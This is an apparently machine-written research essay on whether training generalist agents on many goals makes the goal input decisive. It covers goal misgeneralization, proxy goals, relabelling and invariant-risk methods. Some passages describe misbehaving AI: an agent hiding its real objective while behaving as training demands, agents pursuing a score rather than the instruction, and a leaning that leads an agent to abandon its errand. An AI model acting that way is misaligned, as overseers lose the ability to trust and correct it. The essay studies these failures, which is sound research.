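# Whether Training on Vast Goal Spaces Makes the Goal Input Decisive in Generalist Agents

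## What it means for a goal input to decide what an agent does

A generalist agent is a single AI system that carries out many kinds of task, such as fetching objects, playing unfamiliar games or operating a computer. Users tell it which goal to pursue through a *goal input*, the part of its input that states the current goal as a formula, an image or a sentence. The goals users can state this way make up the agent's *goal space*, which for some agents contains millions of goals. Developers who train an agent across such a space often hope that it will pursue whatever goal the input states and nothing else. High training scores do not establish this, because an agent can get them by following other cues that happened to coincide with the right behaviour.

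### Policies with and without a goal input

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, imitation learning or a mixture of the two. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard form of reinforcement learning. At each time t, the agent observes the state of its environment, s_t, picks an action a_t using a rule called the *policy*, and receives a numerical reward r_t. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

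In the simplest case, the designers write one reward function for one task, and the agent's observations don't need to specify that task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents of this kind to collect a coin in the platform game CoinRun. Such an agent never receives the word "coin" or a picture of one as its target. After training, it keeps pursuing whatever it has learned to pursue, and its users have no input through which to ask for something else.

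A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as a separate input. It is usually written π(a | s, g), as in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), meaning the probability of action a given an observation s and a goal g. Here, *scene* means s, everything the agent observes apart from the goal input. In training, Andrychowicz and colleagues give every goal g its own reward function r_g, which may only check whether the current state satisfies the goal. They draw a starting state and a goal together from a distribution p(s₀, g) at the start of each episode, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) uses XLand, a family of simulated worlds from DeepMind, where the agent observes its surroundings and its own goal but never the reward.

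If the joint distribution p(s₀, g) tends to pair certain goals with certain scenes, an agent can guess the goal from its surroundings and may never need to read the goal input. When designers draw goals independently of scenes, the scene gives no hint of which goal is in force.

Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of rewards. Someone performs the task, and the learner adjusts its policy until the demonstrated actions become probable. He and Myers (2023), in *Goal representations for instruction following*, describe a version that uses language, in which each recording has a written instruction and the policy learns to reproduce the expert's actions given that instruction. They report that this method requires people to label every recording and generalizes poorly to new scenes and behaviours. Like learning from rewards, imitation learning corrects the policy only on the combinations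 of scene and goal that occurred in training.

A goal-conditioned agent is, formally, still an agent with one task. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents goal conditioning as ordinary reinforcement learning with a goal added to the observation. The agent's single task is then to achieve whatever goal it is given, and it can learn this task wrongly, as it can any other.

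### How a correct reward can teach a wrong goal

Suppose a trainer wants a robot that fetches a red or a blue ball on request. Every training room contains one of each. The trainer tosses a coin, says "red" or "blue", and rewards the robot only if it brings back that ball. The red ball always happens to be by the door, and the blue one is always somewhere else.

After enough practice the robot makes no mistakes, and two different rules could explain this. It may go to the ball of the colour named. Or it may take the ball by the door when it hears "red" and the other ball when it hears "blue", which doesn't require it to distinguish colours. The link between redness and the door is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a cue and the right behaviour that holds in training and can break afterwards. Fetching by position is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that earned as much reward in training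 as the intended one. If somebody then puts the blue ball by the door and the red ball under the window, the room becomes a *distinguishing situation*, one in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour. A robot that learned positions will respond to "red" by travelling smoothly to the door and returning with the blue ball.

That outcome is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, although the reward was correct in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts this with goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what people intended. The agent's competence also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from a plain breakdown, such as a robot driving into the wall because it has never encountered a room with a window.

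Neither distinction requires any claim about what the robot desires. Langosco and colleagues offer a behavioural test with two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its movements must be more probable if it is optimizing some reward function than if it is running an arbitrary, unoptimized policy.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines precisely when a training situation distinguishes a proxy goal from the true one. A situation fails to distinguish them if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so it never produces a training signal against the proxy. The definition does not require the reverse, because what matters is whether training punishes pursuit of the proxy. The condition is also strict. A room with both balls by the door counts as distinguishing,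 because a robot can satisfy "take a ball from beside the door" and still pick up the wrong one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a few distinguishing situations may not be enough to rule out a proxy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If distinguishing situations make up a share of training no greater than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere will pass. For example, if the furnishers swap the balls in one room out of 200, the robot that goes by position loses at most 0.005 on average, so a trainer who accepts anything within 0.01 of perfect will accept it. The theorem shows only that such a policy can survive training. Which rule the robot learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have the advantage because they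 often rest on simpler features or bring reward more often.

### Responsiveness, fidelity and residual preference

Calling the goal input decisive could mean that the agent's behaviour changes with the input, that the agent achieves the goal the input specifies, or that nothing else steers the agent. These claims need different tests, because one can be true of an agent when another is false.

*Responsiveness* is the degree to which behaviour changes when the goal input changes and the scene stays the same. To measure it, a tester repeatedly starts the robot from the same point in the same room, changes only the instruction and compares the results. This gives an estimate of how far π(a | s, g) differs from π(a | s, g′). The test is easy to run because nobody has to judge whether an action was correct, but it therefore can't show whether the robot did what it was told. In the room with the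 swapped balls, the robot that goes by position is as responsive as a robot can be, even though it gets the blue ball when told "red" and the red ball when told "blue".

*Fidelity* is the degree to which the agent brings about what the goal input names, even when familiar cues point elsewhere. To test it, the tester moves the cues away from the named object and counts how often the agent still reaches the object. Successes in the old rooms are weak evidence, because an agent that follows the cues succeeds there too. The test can also miss cues the tester doesn't think of. Suppose the robot has been finding the red ball by a lamp that always stands next to it. A tester who suspects it is using the door will move the ball and the lamp together, and the robot will still succeed. The test must also cover many goals. A robot that ignores its instructions and always brings the red ball, wherever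 it lies, scores perfectly on fidelity if the tester only asks for red, even though it has no responsiveness at all.

*Residual preference* is a stable tendency that the agent shows across goals and that no goal input specifies. For example, a robot might bring whichever of two balls its owner requests, in every arrangement anyone has tried. But when the owner says only "bring a ball" and both balls are equally far away, it brings the red one nineteen times out of twenty. When sent for a cup, it detours past the red ball. The robot is responsive and faithful, but it still has a preference that didn't come from the instruction.

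A tester can find such leanings by giving the agent goals that leave a choice open, or that have nothing to do with the choice, and checking whether the same tendency appears under all of them. The options have to be equally far away, because discounting rewards speed under every goal and so makes the nearer ball the better choice. Some leanings will be harmless, because the agent has to break ties somehow. A leaning that persists when it slows the agent down or conflicts with the instruction is a stronger sign that the goal input does not fully determine what the agent does.

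Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran the closest equivalent of this test for agents without a goal input. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of fixed colour and shape in a maze, most of them on one object and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest, although training had not required the agents to rank objects. Features of the first object also still had some influence on agents' choices after training on the second.

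A version of this test for goal-conditioned agents would repeat the pairs under many different instructions and look for an ordering that stays the same. Finding none would show little by itself, because a robot that moves at random has no residual preference but also has no responsiveness or fidelity.

### Two hypotheses about goal variety

On the optimistic hypothesis, broad goal variety breaks the correlations that lead to misgeneralization. An agent keeps relying on a cue only while the cue agrees with the right behaviour. When the agent has one goal, many cues can agree with it throughout training. When the agent may be asked for a ball, a lamp or a clear floor in the same room, a habit that earns reward under one instruction loses it under the next, and only the goal input reliably separates the cases. Varied goals can also rearrange the scenes, since an agent that must sometimes put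 the red ball under the table will eventually have to fetch it from there. A large enough goal space will produce such distinguishing situations by accident, even if the designers never guessed that the door was a problem. Langosco and colleagues give this view some support from agents with a single goal, which went after the wrong thing less often as the position of the reward varied more in training.

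The sceptical hypothesis is that variety removes the coarse correlations and leaves subtler ones. If the red ball still lies by the door whenever someone asks for it, adding ten thousand instructions about cups, keys and lamps to the robot's training will not reveal that it has learned to go to the door rather than to the ball. On this view, variation helps only if it affects the particular cue the agent uses, and nobody has a list of those cues. Langosco and colleagues also provide evidence for this view. Their agents trained in procedurally generated environments that were diverse by design, but preventing goal misgeneralization required a different kind of diversity. They also describe varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since without it an agent does not become competent enough to pursue any goal in a new environment.

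Giving an agent some explicit goals does not obviously solve this problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied agents in a simple environment where the input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for reasons the experimenters could not explain. The paper explores the suggestion that subtle features of the environment determined which goal the agents pursued. Because the input could not specify some of the agents' goals, the result bears only indirectly on agents whose input can specify all of them.

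A theorem about a related problem suggests the same conclusion. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that receives a question as input and should report what it believes. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead have learned to give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so wide variety in training might still make this unwanted rule unlikely.

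Under both hypotheses, the agent's behaviour should change when its instruction changes, so observing that change does little to decide between them. The hypotheses differ on how faithfully the agent will follow its goal when a cue that never varied in training is changed, and on whether the agent's leanings persist across goals.

Whether the goal input is decisive matters most for proposals in which AI systems get their goals from outside. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI can take the form of services that perform tasks under the guidance of concrete human goals, and need not be an agent with purposes of its own. A table in Drexler's *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) contrasts an autonomous agent, whose default goals are resources and autonomy, with a service, whose only goal is to complete its task. If a developer builds such a service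 out of one broadly trained agent, that description is accurate only to the extent that the goal input is decisive in all three senses.

If the goal input does not fully decide what an agent does, making the agent more skilled would not fix that. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that plans with learned models of its environment and of reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better environment model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

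## When varied goals force an agent to read its goal input

Training rewards an agent for reading its goal input only when that input contains information the agent can't get elsewhere. Suppose the scene determines the goal, so that some rule f gives g = f(s) for every scene s and goal g paired in training. Then for any goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g), there is a second policy, π̃(a | s) = π(a | s, f(s)), that works out the goal from the scene and doesn't use the goal input. The two policies give every action the same probability in every training situation. They therefore earn the same reward or, in imitation learning, match the demonstrations equally well, so more training of the same kind can't favour one over the other.

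Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this condition in terms of information. The conditional entropy H(g | s) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone who has seen the scene remains about the goal. It is 0 if the scene settles the matter and 1 if two goals are still equally likely. The mutual information I(g; a | s) measures how much the goal and the right action reveal about each other to someone who already knows the scene, and it obeys

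I(g; a | s) = H(g | s) − H(g | s, a) ≤ H(g | s).

If H(g | s) is zero, the scene already determines the goal, so the goal input adds no information about the action. Lian and colleagues argue that many robot datasets are close to this case because operators usually repeat one task in one fixed scene, and a cabinet in view nearly always means "open the cabinet". In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), where each training scene determined the task, a humanoid robot broke the ice blocks in 84% of trials when the instruction was "The weather is nice today".

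When the goal input is redundant, training doesn't require the agent to read it, but the agent may still learn to do so. Both π and π̃ are optimal, so the agent learns whichever is easier, as it does with an intended goal and a proxy.

### The number of goals possible in one scene

In the earlier example of the robot that fetches a red or a blue ball, the trainer might prepare 100 rooms. In 90 of them, she saves effort by putting out only the ball she is about to request. In the other 10, she puts out both and tosses a coin to decide which to request. A robot that ignores her words succeeds in all 90 one-ball rooms and, by guessing, in about 5 of the others, so it scores about 95%.

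More generally, let a share q of scenes give the goal away, and let each remaining scene allow K equally likely goals that call for different behaviour. A competent policy that ignores the goal input, and gets one attempt, then succeeds with probability

q + (1 − q)/K.

| Share of scenes that give the goal away (q) | Success without the goal input, K = 2 | Success without the goal input, K = 10 |
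|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |

Experiments on LIBERO-Goal closely match the bottom right-hand figure. LIBERO-Goal is a set of ten simulated robot tasks that share one scene. Lian and colleagues and *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) both found that policies trained without instructions succeed there about a tenth of the time.

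Ignoring the goal input lowers the robot's success rate by (1 − q)(1 − 1/K), so adding colours can never raise the loss above 1 − q. With q at 0.9, going from two colours of ball to ten raises the loss from 5 percentage points to 9, and a million colours would raise it to just under 10. The trainer could reach 10 points with only two colours by putting both balls in 20 of every 100 rooms instead of 10. If she stops training once the robot is within one point of perfect, a robot that ignores the goal input will miss that threshold only if more than 2% of the two-colour rooms contain both balls.

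The formula assumes equally likely goals. If the trainer asks for red four times out of five, a robot that always brings red scores 80% even where both balls are present, so 1/K should be replaced by the probability of the most common goal in that scene. Goals that one behaviour can satisfy together should count as one. "Bring the red ball" and "fetch me the red one" are the same goal, and the two colours also become one goal if the trainer rewards a robot for bringing both balls.

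Suppose the robot has a million goals, but each occurs in its own house, where nobody ever requests anything else. Then q is 1. The robot can get a perfect score by recognising the house, so the reward gives it no incentive to read the instruction. Having two balls in one room would give it more incentive. The incentive depends on how many goals are possible in the same scene, not on the total across all scenes, however large.

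One possible objection is that recognising a million houses takes a great deal of memory, while reading an instruction takes little. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) makes a version of this point about meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. The examples identify the task, much as a goal input does. In one of the paper's cases, the model must report how far an object has turned from its standard pose. With few training objects, it can memorise each one's standard pose and ignore the examples, but it then fails on new objects. Yin and colleagues expect such memorising to store more information in the network's weights than adapting to the examples would, and designed a training penalty based on that difference.

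The total number of goals therefore matters indirectly, by affecting what is easy to learn, but it is a weak safeguard. Yin and colleagues found that two common meta-learning methods often led to memorisation anyway. A robot also may not need to memorise each house, since a rule like "pick up the only thing that isn't furniture" could work in most of them.

The more dependable remedy in that paper is to make tasks *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no single model can solve them all without looking at the examples. This is easy in image classification, where the designer can reshuffle which number stands for which class in every task. Choosing between two balls by coin toss does the same for the robot. Some domains don't allow such randomization, and Yin and colleagues give the example of medical prescriptions, which nobody can assign to symptoms at random. A household robot has a milder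 form of the problem, because people only ask for a kettle where there is one.

### When the agent's own behaviour gives the goal away

A coin toss makes the goal unpredictable when the trainer gives the instruction, but much less so a few seconds later. Once the robot has heard "red" and set off for the door, its last few movements show which ball it is after. If the robot remembers those movements as a history h, the remaining uncertainty about the goal, H(g | s, h), falls to zero soon after the start, even where H(g | s) began at a full bit. The goal also stays fixed for the whole episode, so a policy can get a perfect score by reading the instruction once and carrying on with whatever it has begun. Its training therefore hasn't prepared it to change course if its owner later calls out "blue instead".

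Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved this for imitation learning and then measured it in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*. A *vision-language-action model* is a policy built on a pretrained vision-and-language model that turns images and an instruction into movements. Li and colleagues define a *committed region* as the set of states in which the demonstrations leave no doubt about the instruction. Inside it, a policy that ignores the instruction has the same training loss as one that reads it. The policy doesn't need a stored history to infer the task, because the position of the arm in the current image can reveal it. If the scene identifies the goal from the outset, the committed region covers the whole episode.

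Their main test used two simulated tasks that differ only in which of two identical bowls the arm should fetch. Two released models, π0 and π0.5, followed a change of instruction at the start in 80 of 80 trials. When the change came 15 steps later, they followed it in only 2 of 80, although the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps from closing on the bowl. The timing fits the theory, because by step 10 a simple classifier given the models' internal image features, with no instruction, could identify the task with at least 96% accuracy, and by then the models' success rate after a switch had fallen to half or less. The models' attention to the words of the instruction barely dropped over the same period, so the words still entered the computation but had little effect on the movement.

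Results from another set of tasks further support the explanation. π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 switches to a different object at step 20, but it followed every switch to a different destination for the same object up to step 40. When the arm is reaching for a bowl, its movement reveals which object it will pick up but not where the object will go. If π0.5 were generally slow to respond to new instructions, both kinds of switch would have been affected.

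The proof depends on which combinations of state and instruction occur in the data, not on how often they occur, so more demonstrations of the usual kind do not solve the problem. Demonstrations in which the instruction changes midway do help. After ordinary imitation training on a few hundred of these, π0.5 followed 87.5% of switches made between commitment and grasp, up from 1.2%. The older π0 reached only 62.5% after similar training. All of these experiments were in simulation, and the retraining covered a single pair of tasks.

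### Why imitation of human play is especially exposed

In demonstrations, a person's past actions predict their next ones very well. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained to copy the driver can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recordings well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes. They call mistaking an effect for a cause in this way *causal misidentification*.

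An agent's record of its own past actions can mislead it, as the dashboard light does. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulator in which a network that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one that didn't. When it drove the car itself, it covered about half the distance the other network did and collided nearly twice as often. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the previous action as the misleading cue in all these cases and calls this the *copycat problem*.

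Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a small example to explain what goes wrong. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without information about the location, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, as it did the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, when the true probability is one half. The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves the probabilities for the location θ unchanged, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ).

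Ortega and colleagues also show that the error disappears if the model observes θ. A goal input should provide the same protection, because it directly supplies the information that the policy would otherwise infer from its own behaviour. But this works only if the policy uses the input, and after the first few steps of each demonstration, imitation training does not favour policies that use it over those that ignore it.

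Recordings of human play make the problem worse because they usually omit what the player was trying to do. A goal label added afterwards may summarise the player's intention poorly, while the player's recent movements give plenty of evidence of it. In that case, history predicts the next action better than the goal label does, so training favours relying on history.

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, met something like this in the video game Minecraft. They started from a model trained on 70,000 hours of play and taught it to accept goals. Even so, it often failed to follow its instruction and fell back on its earlier habits. Their experiment doesn't separate the influence of history from that of the scene. They countered the habits with *classifier-free guidance*, which computes the policy's action scores with and without the goal and exaggerates the difference:

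scores = (1 + λ) × (scores with goal) − λ × (scores without goal).

With a well-chosen λ, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as with λ = 0. The method can only amplify an existing response. When Li and colleagues tried a related technique on π0.5, it rescued 8 or 9 of 20 switches just after the robot had committed, and at most 1 of 20 at any later point.

Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because the agent practises on its own actions and loses reward if it treats an early mistake as proof that the mistake was right. But if the instruction never changes during an episode, training gives the agent no more incentive than an imitator has to notice a changed instruction. Removing memory altogether has a serious drawback, as *MOON* (2026) found with agents that navigate by written directions. Clearing the history raised success from 13.7% to 28.6%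 for agents that had strayed from the route, but lowered it from 76.0% to 48.3% for agents still on course.

### How hindsight relabelling changes the pairing

An agent with a very large goal space will fail at most of its early attempts and so receive almost no reward. *Hindsight relabelling* makes use of these failures by treating whatever the agent reached as its intended goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent must turn one random string of bits into another, one flip at a time, and is rewarded only for an exact match. Their learning algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Relabelling is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the world responds to them. According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), any goal can be substituted as long as the trainer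 can recompute the reward for it.

Relabelling attaches several goals to the same moment. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results with four or eight extra goals per step, taken from states that the agent reached later in the episode. This raises H(g | s), but H(g | s) is only an upper limit on I(g; a | s), which can stay at zero as H(g | s) grows. Suppose a person once crossed a room to the door, picked up the red ball and carried it back. Hindsight can label the person's first step "go to the door", "hold the red ball" or "bring the red ball". The step is the same under every label, so a robot can copy it without reading the label. The label starts to matter when the person sets off from the same spot in a different direction in another recording.

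Whether relabelled data teaches an agent to read its goal input depends largely on whether failures remain in the data. Andrychowicz and colleagues keep the original goal alongside the relabelled ones. If the robot is told "blue" and brings red, the episode counts as a failure under "blue" and a success under "red". Since the scene and the actions are identical, only the goal input can account for the difference in reward. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) contrasts this with supervised relabelling, which imitates the relabelled behaviour and makes no use of the mismatch with the original goal. Under supervised relabelling, a robot that ignores its instructions and always brings the red ball would have every episode labelled "red". Every label would fit, H(g | s) would be zero, and further training on this data would reinforce the habit.

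Relabelled human play has a related weakness. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020), a person looks at randomly chosen stretches of robot play and writes an instruction that would have produced each one. The instructions therefore match the behaviour, but the players' habits determine which goals occur in which scenes. If players who see a ball by the door always pick it up, relabelling will never pair that view with a request for something else.

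In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) prove that such gaps can remain even with unlimited data. In their five-state example, some recordings go from state 2 to state 3 and others from state 3 to state 4, but none goes from 2 to 4. Supervised relabelling takes its goals from later in the same recording, so it never trains on state 2 with goal 4, although the data contain both halves of the route. They therefore borrow goals from other recordings that pass close by, which improved success by up to 2.5 times. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) generate the missing goals with a learned model of which states are reachable, which raised average success on simulated navigation tasks from 31% to 79%.

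Relabelling can also vary the goal within a single sequence. Lifshitz and colleagues do this for STEVE-1 by switching at random intervals to a new goal from later in the same recording. This helps somewhat against leakage through history, but the player was about to achieve each new goal anyway, so continuing the player's course is still correct. The switches don't include the conflict between history and goal that arises when a user changes their mind.

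### What a high training score then implies

The success formula also implies that a policy scoring above q + (1 − q)/K must be using its goal input somewhere. If the robot in the 100 rooms scores 99%, where ignoring the trainer would give 95%, it must be right in about nine of the ten rooms that contain both balls. It therefore responds to the trainer's request in those rooms when it chooses which way to go. The score doesn't show what it would do in the other 90 rooms if someone made an unexpected request.

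Even in the ten rooms, the robot may be using the words in an unintended way. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes an idealised policy that finds the most similar instruction from training and repeats the movements that went with it, without locating the named object in the scene. The robot that goes to the door when it hears "red" works much like this. If the red ball is always at the door, this robot scores 100% in these rooms, where one that ignores its instructions would score 50%.

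## What varied goals leave undetermined

An agent that reads its goal input can still misunderstand the goal's wording, keep biases that training never penalized, or try to maximize its score instead of following the instruction. A larger goal space helps with each problem only under certain conditions.

### Meanings that agree on every training scene

Suppose an agent is trained in a world whose objects come in three colours (purple, black and yellow) and four shapes (sphere, cube, pyramid and slab). There are 12 kinds of object, and so 12 goals like "go near the purple sphere". If the trainer only ever asks for the purple sphere, and nothing else in the room is purple or round, the agent does equally well by going near anything purple or anything round. Training with more of these objects and goals doesn't always help. If the only objects are purple spheres, black cubes and yellow pyramids,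 each colour still comes with only one shape, so the agent can ignore either colour or shape.

Now suppose the trainer uses all 12 goals equally often. Whether the agent can succeed without following the intended rule then depends on the other objects in the room. The table below compares five rules, each of which the agent applies in the same way to the other 11 goals. The agent gets one attempt and picks at random among the objects that fit its rule. The objects stand well apart, and black ones are always the darkest and yellow ones the brightest.

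| Agent's rule for "go near the purple sphere" | Success with only the named object present | Success with all 12 objects present |
|---|---|---|
| Go near any object | 100% | 8% |
| Go near anything purple | 100% | 25% |
| Go near any sphere | 100% | 33% |
| Go near the sphere of medium brightness | 100% | 100% |
| Touch the purple sphere | 100% | 100% |

Training on the full grid excludes any rule that ignores colour or shape, because both vary. It doesn't exclude a rule based on something that always accompanies a colour or a shape. The brightness rule would fail on a pale purple sphere next to a darker yellow one, but training includes no such pair. Adding a fourth colour would reveal the brightness rule only if that colour were as bright as one of the others. Training also doesn't exclude the touching rule, because an agent that touches the sphere is also near it. Placing a sphere behind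 glass would distinguish touching it from being near it.

When training covers the whole grid, the trainer also can't tell whether the agent has learned to combine colours with shapes or has memorised 12 separate answers. The trainer could find out by leaving "yellow slab" out of training and asking for it later, but then training would no longer cover the whole grid.

This argument has three premises. First, training rewards what the agent does, regardless of how it interprets the words. Second, for any finite set of scenes, some wrong reading gives the right behaviour in all of them. Third, the agent may find a wrong reading as easy to learn as the intended one. The third premise is the most doubtful, because a large goal space uses the same words repeatedly. "Near" might also appear in "don't go near the purple sphere", where an agent that takes it to mean "touching" would stop a few centimetres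 away and lose its reward. Each new use of a word eliminates some readings, and the intended one is often the simplest one that fits every use. But this reply doesn't work against the brightness rule, because replacing "purple" with "medium brightness" in every instruction, including the negative ones, wouldn't change which behaviour earns reward.

### How many environments expose a false cue

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how much variety it takes to eliminate false cues in a simpler problem, training a classifier to choose between two labels. The classifier's training data come from several *environments*, such as different hospitals. Some features relate to the correct label in the same way in every environment, while others are unreliable because their relation to the label changes between environments. *Invariant risk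 minimization* is a training method that looks for features on which the same classifier is the best choice in every training environment.

When the data mix the features linearly, this method finds the reliable features if there are more training environments than unreliable features. Otherwise, some classifier that uses unreliable features passes the method's test of invariance and makes fewer training errors than the intended classifier. In the proof, a weighted blend of unreliable features looks invariant if the same classifier is best for it in every environment, and each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. With 50 environments and 100 unreliable features, there are 50 equations for 100 unknown weights, so a suitable blend exists. For the ball-fetching robot, such a blend might combine the door, the lamp and the time of day, and work in all 50 training houses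 but not in the next one.

An extra environment helps only if the false cue relates to the goal differently there. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that its method depends on spurious correlations varying across the training environments. If the red ball lies by the door in a thousand houses, those houses count as only one environment for telling the ball apart from the door.

The problem is worse when the data mix the features non-linearly, as images do. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the reliable one on almost all the training data but uses unreliable features in any environment far enough from those in training. If the correlation between those features and the label is reversed there, the classifier is almost always wrong. Only training environments that roughly cover the range of possible ones would prevent this. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization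 Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives cases where the method fails even with infinitely many training environments. These proofs show that a bad solution would pass the method's test, but they don't show how often a network would learn it.

Other methods need much less variety. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) compares small groups of environments in turn and discards combinations of features whose distribution changes within a group. Under its assumptions, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of unreliable features, so doubling those features adds a fixed number of environments. For 100 unreliable features, the basic method in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) needs 101 environments, but a version that uses ten classes needs only 11. This gives the optimistic hypothesis some support, since more possible answers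 within each environment can make up for having fewer environments. However, both methods need to know which environment each example came from. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary training, which minimises average error, can still fail when there are no more environments than unreliable features.

Training on more tasks can also introduce false cues. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, point out that a network shared between tasks must represent every feature that any of them needs, so each task has access to features that may matter only for the others. They prove the effect for two yes-or-no tasks that depend on separate features. If the two answers agree either more often or less often than half the time in training, the best classifier for each task gives some weight to the other task's feature. If they agree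 exactly half the time, a classifier trained on limited data still gives that feature a little weight because of noise.

In one experiment, each image contained a digit on the left and another on the right, and the correlation between the two digits changed after training. A network trained on both digits scored slightly higher in training than networks trained on one (98.7% against 98.1%) but lower after the correlation changed (84.6% against 87.4%). Irrelevant features accounted for 33% of its sensitivity, compared with 26% for the networks trained on one digit. On a purely synthetic dataset, the shares were 25% and 13%.

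Similarly, a robot that learns to fetch lamps has to represent lamps, and may then use them to find the red ball. But the damage in these experiments came mostly from correlated answers. A trainer can remove that correlation by placing the lamps independently of the balls, though the smaller effect of limited data remains.

### Choices that no goal rewards or punishes

Even an agent that understands every instruction correctly may have leanings of its own, because most goals leave some choices open. "Bring the cup" doesn't specify which side of the table to pass or which ball to stand beside while waiting, so several behaviours score equally well. The choice between them depends on the network's starting weights, its architecture, the order of its training or what it learned in pretraining. Because the network uses the same weights in every room, it may make the same arbitrary choice in all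 of them. This habit doesn't lower the agent's score on any goal, so it can settle into a residual preference.

A little algebra shows why the number of goals doesn't prevent this. Let R_g(b) be the score of behaviour b under goal g. Let h(b) measure how well b satisfies some leaning, such as staying close to red balls, and suppose it always lies between 0 and 1 in training. Consider an agent that chooses the behaviour with the highest value of

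R_g(b) + ηh(b),

where η is the strength of the leaning. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all training goals and scenes, between the best score and the next best. If η is less than Δ, the agent always chooses a behaviour with the best possible score, and the leaning only breaks ties. It earns exactly as much as an agent without the leaning, whether training includes one goal or a million.

The leaning can still matter after training. Suppose Δ is 0.01, η is 0.005, h counts the red balls nearby, and no training room has more than one. If the agent then comes across a storeroom with ten, staying there is worth 0.05 to it. It will give up anything less than 0.05 of its score to stay, and may abandon its errand.

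A larger goal space limits how strong such a leaning can be. It will probably include some goals under which two behaviours score almost the same, which makes Δ smaller, so only a weaker leaning goes unpenalised. Discounting has a similar effect, because even a short detour then lowers the return. Varied requests also cancel out habits that the goals would have taught, such as always approaching red, though perhaps not habits left over from pretraining.

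The weakest premise is that the network makes its arbitrary choices consistently. If it breaks ties differently in every room, it has no stable preference. Brown and Young found fairly consistent object rankings, but their agents had no goal input. XLand agents do have one, and their tendency to avoid conflict with other players may be an example of a stable preference.

Training may also put some pressure on preferences that don't affect behaviour. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) discuss an agent that hides its real objective and behaves exactly as its training demands. They expect that objective to stay largely fixed because it hardly affects the agent's outputs. Only random drift and any built-in penalty on long or slow computations would change it. Such a penalty could also remove a preference for red balls that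 doesn't affect behaviour, unless the preference requires no extra computation because it comes with the way the network represents colour.

### Following the instruction or following the score

Every training goal comes with a process that scores the result. An agent can therefore do well either by pursuing the goal given in the input or by pursuing a high score. It has to read the input in both cases, because the input also indicates what the scorer will check. If the scoring is flawless, both strategies earn the same reward on every goal, so adding goals doesn't distinguish them.

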